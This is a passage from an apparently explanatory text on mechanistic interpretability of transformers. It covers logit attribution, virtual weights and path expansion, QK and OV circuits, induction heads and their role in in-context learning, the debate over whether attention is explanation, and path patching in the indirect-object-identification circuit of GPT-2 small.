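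A layer's small net contribution can also be the sum of large ones that mostly cancel out. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) divides each layer's contribution among features, which are directions in the model's internal space that represent concepts. In one example, the final layer contributed only 0.7 to the logit difference, because features for "assume" and similar verbs offset most of the 3.5 contributed by features related to verifying and checking.

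An attention head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so we can split its contribution further by position. Ferrando and colleagues used this to trace logits back to words. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a logit difference of 3.1. Their method attributes this difference to "report", the singular noun that determines the verb's form. Since the stream at each word's position gradually takes in information from other words, one version of the method also estimates this mixing.

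On a set of grammatical tests, both versions ranked the relevant word higher than gradient-based or word-deletion methods did. "Relevant" here means relevant under the rules of grammar, and a model could in principle rely on a different word.

### Treating each head separately

Direct logit attribution gives each head its own term, even though most software multiplies the stacked results of all the heads by one large matrix. To show that the two calculations agree, Elhage and colleagues cut this matrix into blocks of columns, one for each head. In GPT-2 small there are 12 blocks of 64 columns, and $r_j$ is the result of head $j$:

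$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r_1 \\ \vdots \\ r_{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{j=1}^{12} W_O^{j}\, r_j$$

For example, suppose two heads produce one number each, 4 and 5, and the matrix has columns (2, 0) and (1, 3). Multiplying everything at once gives (2·4 + 1·5, 0·4 + 3·5) = (13, 15). Multiplying each head's result by its own column gives 4·(2, 0) = (8, 0) and 5·(1, 3) = (5, 15), which also add up to (13, 15).

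All the heads in a layer receive the same stream, and none receives another's output within that layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about John and Mary, therefore describes the model as a loop that adds each head's output to the stream in turn. The heads are independent only within a layer, since a head in layer 8 receives whatever the heads in layers 1 to 7 added.

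### Virtual weights between distant layers

Suppose an MLP layer near the start of the model adds the vector $W_{\text{out}}\,x$ to the stream, where $x$ holds the activities of its neurons. Ten layers later, another MLP layer multiplies the stream by its input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$. The stream is a sum, and the early vector is still one of its terms, so part of the result is

$$W_{\text{in}}\,(W_{\text{out}}\,x) = (W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}})\,x$$

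If the normalization scale is held fixed, the product $W_{\text{in}} W_{\text{out}}$ acts as a direct connection between an earlier layer with output weights $W_{\text{out}}$ and a later layer with input weights $W_{\text{in}}$, although the model stores no such matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the entries of this product virtual weights. The virtual weight between two neurons is the dot product of the vector that the first neuron adds to the residual stream and the second neuron's input weights. Replacing $W_{\text{in}}$ with the unembedding matrix gives a neuron's direct effect on every logit.

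Layers in between can weaken such a connection by adding the opposite of the early vector, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

Until recently, researchers had mostly calculated virtual weights for a few components at a time. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, did so for all components of seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To compare connections, he used a score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced for pairs of heads. If $W$ is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and $R$ the matrix with which a later one reads from it, the score is

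$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It lies between 0 and 1. For matrices that are oriented at random, the average of $C^2$ is 1 divided by the width of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other. The earlier head can affect the queries, keys or values of the later one, which makes 28,512 possible connections. Wang found 1,051 that were exceptionally strong for their kind. These often skipped several layers, with a median distance of five layers between the connected heads, compared with four for all possible pairs. Neurons also formed 140,927 strong connections, in which the output vector of one neuron and the input vector of the other had a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute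 value. Random vectors would give about 14.

These scores come from the weights alone, so they show which connections are possible, but not whether the model uses them. Wang grouped the heads of GPT-2 small by their connections and tested one group of 30, which included five heads known to help the model continue repeated text. He gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model normally predicts the copy much better than the original, but fixing the outputs of the 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this advantage. Doing the same to random groups of 30 heads typically removed 1.9%. The five known heads alone accounted for 60.8%.

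Some virtual weights are probably by-products of a model storing more features than the residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so a later layer receives a little of what was meant for other layers. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) studied a toy model with a 128 × 128 matrix of virtual weights that contained this interference. Keeping only the weights that its method ranked highest gave a lower error than keeping them all.

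### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

Elhage and colleagues applied the same idea to whole models made only of attention layers. They first run the model on a text and save the attention weights of every head. With those weights held fixed, each head is a linear map. Let $H_1$ be the sum of the heads in the first layer, $H_2$ the sum of those in the second, $I$ the stream's own passage past a layer, and $x_0$ the embeddings. Leaving out normalization, the logits of a two-layer model are a product that we can multiply out like $(1+b)(1+a)$:

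$$W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1)\,x_0 = W_U x_0 + W_U H_1 x_0 + W_U H_2 x_0 + W_U H_2 H_1 x_0$$

This step is called path expansion. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) compares it to perturbation theory, in which physicists write a result as a simple first term plus successive corrections.

In the first term, a token's embedding goes straight to the unembedding. This direct path uses only the current token, and it often captures common word pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". The second and third terms contain the paths through a single head. In the last term, information passes through two heads in turn. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the pair brings in information from two tokens back.

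To measure the effect of paths through two heads, called virtual attention heads, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model several times with the same saved attention weights. In one run they left all the heads' outputs out of the stream, so only the direct path remained, and saved what the heads would have added. In the next run they added those saved outputs in place of the new ones, which allowed paths through one head but not two. The difference between this run and the complete model was the effect of the two-head paths, and it was small. The test does not measure how an earlier head influences where a later head attends, because the attention weights were fixed. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual attention heads matter more in larger models.

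The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them all. If we fix the attention weights and ignore the MLP layers, the number of paths is

$$13^{12} = 23{,}298{,}085{,}122{,}481$$

or about 23 trillion. Someone who inspected one path per second would need about 740,000 years. There is one direct path, 144 paths go through a single head and 9,504 go through two, but more than three quarters of the total go through eleven or twelve. The expansion is correct for a model of any depth, but it only makes a deep model readable if somebody can show that a small number of the paths matter.

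Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) published the same decomposition in *Attention is not all you need*, a few months before Elhage and colleagues, and gave a reason to expect long paths to matter less. They proved that in a network of only attention layers, without residual connections, the vectors at all positions rapidly converge to the same vector as the network gets deeper, provided the weights are not too large. Each head averages over positions, and repeated averaging removes the differences between the vectors. Paths that bypass most layers preserve these differences. However, the paths aren't independent, because each head belongs to a huge number of them and its attention weights depend on everything earlier layers added.

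### The same idea in image networks

Adding a layer's output to its input was common in image networks before transformers existed. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described such networks as collections of paths. Each block $f_i$ adds its output to its input, so for two blocks

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)$$

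With $n$ blocks, data can take $2^n$ routes, since it can go through each block or past it.

Veit and colleagues tested this view by deleting blocks from trained networks. In a 54-block residual network that classifies small photographs, deleting a single block had no noticeable effect unless the block reduced the image's resolution, and even then the effect was modest. In a 15-layer VGG network, which has no skip connections, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting a block from the residual network leaves half of its routes intact, whereas VGG has only one route.

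These routes are not separate terms of a sum, unlike the paths of an attention-only transformer, because the block $f_2$ contains non-linear functions. Its output for $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$ generally differs from the sum of its outputs for $y_0$ and $f_1(y_0)$. For example, ReLU outputs 3 for the input 3 and 0 for the input −2, which add up to 3, but it outputs 1 for the input 3 + (−2).

Transformers and residual image networks both contain non-linear functions, but in different places. Elhage and colleagues stress that residual image networks apply them to the stream itself or whenever a block reads from it. In the version that Veit and colleagues studied, each block normalizes its input and applies ReLU before the first multiplication by weights. This puts a ReLU between the output weights of one block and the input weights of the next, so the two don't combine into a fixed virtual weight. Apart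 from normalization, a transformer layer begins with a matrix multiplication and applies its non-linear functions afterward.

### Splitting an MLP layer into neurons

The path expansion of Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The activation function prevents anyone from multiplying out the paths through them. But an MLP layer's output is still a sum over its neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote it as

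$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key $k_i$, its vector of input weights, and a value $v_i$, the vector it adds to the stream. The better the input matches the key, the more of the value the neuron adds. These keys and values are fixed weights, unlike those of an attention head, which the model computes separately for each text.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For ten random neurons in each layer, 160 in all, the researchers collected the 25 beginnings of training sentences that activated the neuron most. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts.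 In the lower layers, the texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes", while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. The students saw only the strongest activations, so the result is only weak evidence of what a neuron does when it is weakly active.

To find out what the neurons add, the researchers multiplied each neuron's value by the output matrix, which gives a score for every token. They compared the highest-scoring token with the word that actually followed the text that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In the upper layers, they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, which is a small share but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Single neurons also didn't usually determine the layer's output. In at least 68% of cases, the highest-scoring token for the whole layer was not the highest-scoring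 token for any of its neurons.

A value can also be meaningful without predicting the exact next word. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) took ten random values per layer from the same Wikipedia model (160 in total) and from GPT-2 small (120). Graduate students noted any pattern shared by at least four of each value's 30 highest-scoring tokens and classified it by meaning, grammar or, in the Wikipedia model only, names. They did the same for random vectors with a similar distribution of entries and for the outputs of whole MLP layers. The table gives the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern. For the layer outputs, it leaves out patterns of punctuation and very common words such as "the".

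| Vectors | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole MLP layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

One value in GPT-2 small promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". Another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where". People easily find patterns in any list of 30 words, so the comparison with random vectors is important. In GPT-2 small, the students classified 24.9% of the top tokens of real values under a pattern of meaning, compared with 4% for random vectors. Most of the real values' top tokens still fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think the students missed some patterns, since they saw the tokens without context and many were rare words or fragments.

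Additivity helped because it let the researchers read the separate vectors that make up a layer's output. The last row of the table shows that the outputs of whole layers were much harder to read. An intervention also supported the readings of the vectors. When the researchers increased the weight of ten chosen values in GPT-2, the model produced almost 50% less toxic text.

Later work has compared these values with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split a model's internal vectors into more readable parts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that the values are nearly as easy to interpret as those features.

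*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) combines the sum over neurons with the sum over layers to search for important paths without listing them all. The procedure fixes the attention weights and neuron activities at their values from one run. It starts with direct logit attribution, divides each component's contribution among the earlier components that supplied its input, and repeats this back to the embeddings, dropping any path whose share becomes tiny. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, a related score for the connections between components predicted how much damage removing each connection would do, with rank correlations within each layer between 0.72 and 0.96.

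Chen and colleagues also tried the procedure on the sentence about John and Mary, for which *Interpretability in the Wild* had identified the main connections by patching. In at least 95% of cases, the procedure found the expected type of earlier head, usually among the top three. But it also attributed a lot to components in the first layer. To check these, they used similar sentences with three different names, which removed the task because no name was repeated. The heads known to matter in layers 2 to 6 then turned up 30 to 70 percentage points less often, but the first layer's components turned up almost as often as before, so they contribute to the logits whether or not there is a task to solve.

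## How do attention heads show where information moves?

Direct logit attribution shows how much an attention head added to a logit, but not where the head got its information or why it attended there. The attention weights show which positions the information came from. To find out what the head copies and why it attends to those positions, Elhage and colleagues split each head into two circuits that researchers can study separately.

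### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps in a head's calculation, and multiplying the weight matrices together removes them. Before the softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$ is (leaving out the division by $\sqrt{64}$)

$$q_t \cdot k_s = (W_Q u_t)^\top (W_K u_s) = u_t^\top\, W_{QK}\, u_s, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

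The head's output at position $t$ simplifies in the same way:

$$a^t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_V u_s = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_{OV}\, u_s, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK circuit, with matrix $W_{QK}$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, with matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from there. In GPT-2 small, both matrices are 768 by 768. Software doesn't compute them, because multiplying by two narrow matrices in turn gives the same result and takes much less computation.

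A head's attention scores depend only on the products of its queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys would leave every score the same, so a single query or key has no fixed meaning. The destination token affects the vector copied from a source token only through the attention weight. If a head gives "election" a weight of 0.4 at two later tokens, it adds the same vector from "election" at both.

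### Freezing the attention weights

Path expansion holds every attention weight at its value from one run of the model, which Elhage and colleagues call freezing the attention patterns. In a model made only of attention layers, computing these weights is the only non-linear step apart from normalization, so freezing them makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens.

For a model with one attention layer, path expansion then gives the logits at position $t$ as

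$$z^t = W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_{h}\sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_s$$

Here $x_s$ is a list with a 1 for the token at position $s$ and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary, and $h$ runs over the heads. The formula leaves out normalization and position vectors. Every token in the text makes a separate contribution to every logit, in proportion to the attention it receives.

The frozen attention weights are specific to one text. If we replaced a token, the real model would usually attend differently, and the formula with the old weights would no longer give the model's logits. We need the QK circuit to explain the attention weights themselves.

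### Reading rules from a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, each circuit becomes a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{QK table} = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E, \qquad \text{OV table} = W_U W_{OV} W_E$$

Each entry in the QK table is a score that helps determine how much one token attends to another. Each entry in the OV table is the amount by which an attended token raises or lowers the logit of a possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but in a head the size of those in GPT-2 small, only about 98,000 weights generate the whole OV table.

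Combining the two tables gives rules that link three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", for example, the head attends from "in" back to "keep", which raises the logit of "mind". Another rule raises the logit of "nes" after "K" if "Israel" came earlier. A reader has to know that Israel's parliament is the Knesset to understand this rule.

The tables also reveal mistakes. Suppose a head helps the model write both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV table must connect "keep" with both "mind" and "bay". For example, if the attention weight is 0.5 in both cases and both OV entries are 4, the head adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at". The head therefore also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

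This happens because a head's effect is a product of the form $f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c)$, where $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next, so no factor depends on $b$ and $c$ together. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables, but they did not measure how much the errors hurt the model's performance. Other terms can offset them. For example, the direct path from "in" to the logits may bring the logit for "bay" back down.

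Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copied, so attending to a token raised that token's logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens. To count these heads without inspecting billions of entries, they used the eigenvalues of each head's OV table $M$. If $Mv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ is positive, then $v$ describes a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, whereas a copying head's table has mostly positive ones. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly. The measure is imperfect, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

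Twelve heads have 24 tables with about 60 billion entries in total. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, in which no step is mysterious but nobody could keep all of it in mind. Single entries can also be misleading. For example, a head's entry for a useful rule may be zero because another head already covers that rule.

### Three ways for heads to combine

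In a model with two or more layers, an earlier head can affect a later head's queries, keys or values. In the table below, (1) marks the earlier head and (2) the later one.

| Type | Matrix product | What the earlier head changes |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_{QK}^{(2)\top} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | The query at the current position |
| K-composition | $W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | The keys at the positions the later head can attend to |
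| V-composition | $W_{OV}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ | The information that the later head copies |

V-composition creates virtual attention heads, while Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. With Q- and K-composition, a head can attend to a token because of the words around it, which a head in a one-layer model cannot do.

Elhage and colleagues scored every pair of heads in a two-layer model for each type of composition. At first they found only significant K-composition, all of it with one first-layer head that mainly attended to the previous token. They later discovered a bug in the software behind these results. The corrected results still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the second-layer heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

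Wang found a similar contrast between the types of composition in larger models. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs have significantly stronger K-composition than randomly oriented weights would give, and 34% have significantly weaker K-composition. For V-composition, the shares are 25% and 65%. Training produces these patterns, since only 2% to 3% of pairs in an untrained model differ that much from chance in either direction. Nobody has explained why so many pairs have unusually weak V-composition.

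### Building an induction head

The second-layer heads that use K-composition in this way are called induction heads. They continue a sequence that has appeared before. Barez and colleagues give the example A B C A B, after which the model should predict C.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The stream at C now contains the information "the token before me was B".
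2. In the second layer, the induction head forms a query at the last B. Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the query matches the position that follows an earlier B.
3. The induction head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the logit of C.

The following table shows the match for the query at position 5.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Matches the query "B"? |
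|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | A | no |
| 3 | C | B | yes |
| 4 | A | C | no |
| 5 | B | A | no |

A one-layer model can't do this, because its key at position 3 depends only on C and the position. The model can copy C, but only where C is generally likely to follow the current token. If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, an induction head usually attends to the special token at the start and adds almost nothing.

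This explanation makes two predictions about the weights. The OV table should copy, and the part of the score that comes from the previous-token head,

$$x_t^\top \left( W_E^\top\, W_{QK}^{(2)}\, W_{OV}^{(1)}\, W_E \right) x_{s-1}$$

should be large when the tokens at $t$ and $s-1$ are the same. The matrix in brackets is again a table from tokens to tokens, so both predictions mean mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues found them for all the induction heads in their model. They had originally noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition, but strong composition alone wouldn't make the eigenvalues positive.

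Researchers also tested the heads on a sequence the model could not have memorized, made of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary and repeated three times. At each repeated token, the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed it earlier. Knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help with random tokens, so this is strong evidence that the heads match and copy.

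Models can also build induction heads through Q-composition. An earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies its position, which the induction head uses to attend one position further on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports signs of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the stream. K-composition also connects GPT-2's heads. In Wang's analysis of the weights of GPT-2 small, one previous-token head in the fifth layer had the strongest K-composition with each of the model's five induction heads.

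### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to use information in its prompt to do a task without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. For this study, they defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's logit. They studied 34 models, including small ones of one to six layers, some without MLP layers, and a series of larger ones with 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

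"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. An advantage of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on average. During training, this advantage rose quickly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed neither this rise nor induction heads.

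The change was visible in the models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. They became better at completing "The Dursleys" after its first appearance, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a position with the key of the position before it:

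$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at C can now contain information about B without help from an earlier layer. As predicted, one-layer models with this change showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. For the larger models, Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model during training. They took these gaps into account when assessing the evidence.

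| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

For large models, Olsson and colleagues relied partly on examples. In the model with 13 billion parameters, one head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June lion: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These heads may match similar meanings in the way simpler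 ones match identical tokens, but a few examples cannot show how much in-context learning works like this. Olsson and colleagues also pointed out that other combinations of heads might form during the same period and contribute to in-context learning.

### What later work changed

Later research confirmed that induction heads are important for copying but weakened the larger claim about in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head adds a vector that represents the task, such as naming a country's capital. Adding that vector in another run can make the model do the task without examples.

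Yin and Steinhardt gave the models ten examples of a task and then a new question. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads did. Some heads scored highly for both functions, so they repeated the test while keeping the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did.

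Much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues comes from the choice of measure. When the measure was the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar division, and also found that models that gain layers during training or reuse layers depend more on induction heads than ordinary models do.

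Yin and Steinhardt saw many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, and never the reverse. They suggested that learning to copy might help a model learn the more abstract mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether induction heads must suddenly form before a model can learn that mechanism. They trained a billion-parameter model but ignored its errors on every token it could have predicted by continuing an earlier matching pair. This excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

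The resulting model was 66% less accurate than a normally trained one at repeating random sequences. Only one of its 128 heads ever put more than 80% of its attention on the token to be copied, compared with 12 in the normal model. On 34 tasks whose answers required more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after examples for other countries, its average accuracy was 19.5%, close to the normal model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it did better than the normal model (22.1% against 15.1%).

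The two models began to learn these tasks at about the same time. Excluding the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely reduced the ability to copy, so the effect depended on which tokens Şahin and colleagues excluded. Their model still had some weak induction heads, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks. So a little induction may still help, but the experiment makes it unlikely that the sudden change seen in normal training is necessary for in-context learning in general.

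Induction heads remain essential for continuing patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing an equal number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a speech model. Of the 50 heads that best matched repeated speech, 25 were also among the best 50 for text.

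Copying doesn't depend on attention heads alone, however. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) removed the strongest induction head from each of eight small models and, separately, the MLP layer at the same depth. Removing the MLP layer hurt copying at least as much. For example, the smallest Pythia model's copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head.

Wang removed two residual stream directions that many heads use and that carry information about position. In six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, this eliminated 82% to 96% of the advantage on repeated sequences, while removing two random directions eliminated at most 3%. But in the three Pythia models, removing the position directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 8 nats, so the models lost far more than the ability to copy.

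Researchers have also studied why induction heads form. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) found that batch size and the length of the training texts predict when induction heads appear, regardless of the model's size. It also found that how often and how reliably word pairs repeat in the data strongly affects whether the heads form at all. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studied a small two-layer model and found that just three dimensions of its parameter space accounted for how an induction head formed.

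### Are attention weights explanations?

Long before researchers analysed heads in this way, many coloured words by their attention weights and treated the brightest words as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They mostly used BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions, followed by a single attention layer that weights the words.

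Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They found that neither was reliably true. Across a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradient scores, another measure of importance, was only about 0.37. In one negative review, the largest attention weight was on "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that emphasised "was", and the network still gave the review a 1% probability of being positive.

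Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights for one text at a time, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention, so those tasks can't show whether attention is informative. On news articles, a network forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while the normal network scored 0.964.

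Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but their weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To test whether the new weights were as meaningful as the originals, they used these weights in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new ones. On one medical task, though, the new weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, but not the only one.

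Elhage and colleagues argue that in attention-only transformers, a head's attention pattern can be interpreted on its own when the head takes its input directly from the embeddings and sends its output directly to the logits. If such a head puts a weight of 0.5 on "keep", halving the entries for "keep" in its OV table gives the exact effect on every logit, apart from normalization. When heads combine through queries, keys or values, a single head's pattern shows only part of how information moves.

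Jain and Wallace's results fit this account. They also tested a simpler network, whose vector at each word contains information about that word alone, and found a correlation of about 0.65 between attention and gradient scores on film reviews. In a BiLSTM, or in the later layers of a transformer, the vector at "waste" also contains information from other words, so attention to that position does not necessarily mean that the word itself was important.

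The size of the copied vector also matters. When no token matches, heads often attend to a default position, such as the start of the text, where the value vector tends to be small. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position, which better measures how much information the head moves.

Induction heads show both the use and the limits of attention patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, the induction head's pattern correctly shows that the model predicts C because it copies the earlier C. But the pattern doesn't show that the head found that C by matching the B before it. The previous-token head attends one position back everywhere, so its pattern looks trivial. Its purpose becomes clear only through K-composition, in which the induction head uses the previous-token head's output to compute its keys.

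Gradient scores can also give too little credit to the token that made an induction head's match possible. The derivative of an attention weight $A$ with respect to its own score before the softmax is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is 0.99. When the head puts almost all its attention on one token, a slight change to that token's key barely affects the prediction, so the gradient score is small.

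## Can these methods explain a whole behaviour of a real model?

Induction heads explain how a model continues repeated text, but most behaviours involve many more components. The best-known attempt to explain a complete one is *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. It studies how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". A circuit is a set of components and connections responsible for a behaviour.

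### Measuring the task

The task is called indirect object identification because "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple rule gives the answer: list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The researchers chose the task partly because such a rule exists.

They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with names, places and objects that are each a single token. Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences. However, its average probability was only 49%, because the model often gave substantial probability to words other than the two names.

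For comparison, the researchers filled the same templates with three different names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These sentences have the same grammar, but no name is repeated, so neither "Anna" nor "Tom" is the correct answer.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output, and every later layer then receives the new value. If the logit difference drops, the head may have written to the logits itself, or it may have changed where a later head attends. Path patching separates these possibilities by measuring one connection at a time, from a sender to a receiver. The sender is a head, and the receiver can be the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of later heads. The procedure takes four runs:

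1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its internal values.
2. Do the same for the sentence with three different names.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the second run. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLP layers recompute, and record what the receiver would now compute.
4. Run the original sentence once more, replacing only the receiver's value with the recorded one. Later layers respond normally, and the researcher measures the logit difference.

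This works because the stream is a sum. If $a$ is the sender's original output and $a'$ its replacement, the stream $h$ that reaches the receiver in the third run becomes

$$h' = h - a + a' + \Delta_{\mathrm{MLP}}$$

where $\Delta_{\mathrm{MLP}}$ is the change in the MLP layers between sender and receiver. No other head contributes to the difference.

### Tracing the answer backwards

The researchers started at the output, with the final stream as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect on the logits. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero), pushed the output towards the correct name. They put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary".

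To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix. They then applied the final normalization and the unembedding to get a score for each token. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

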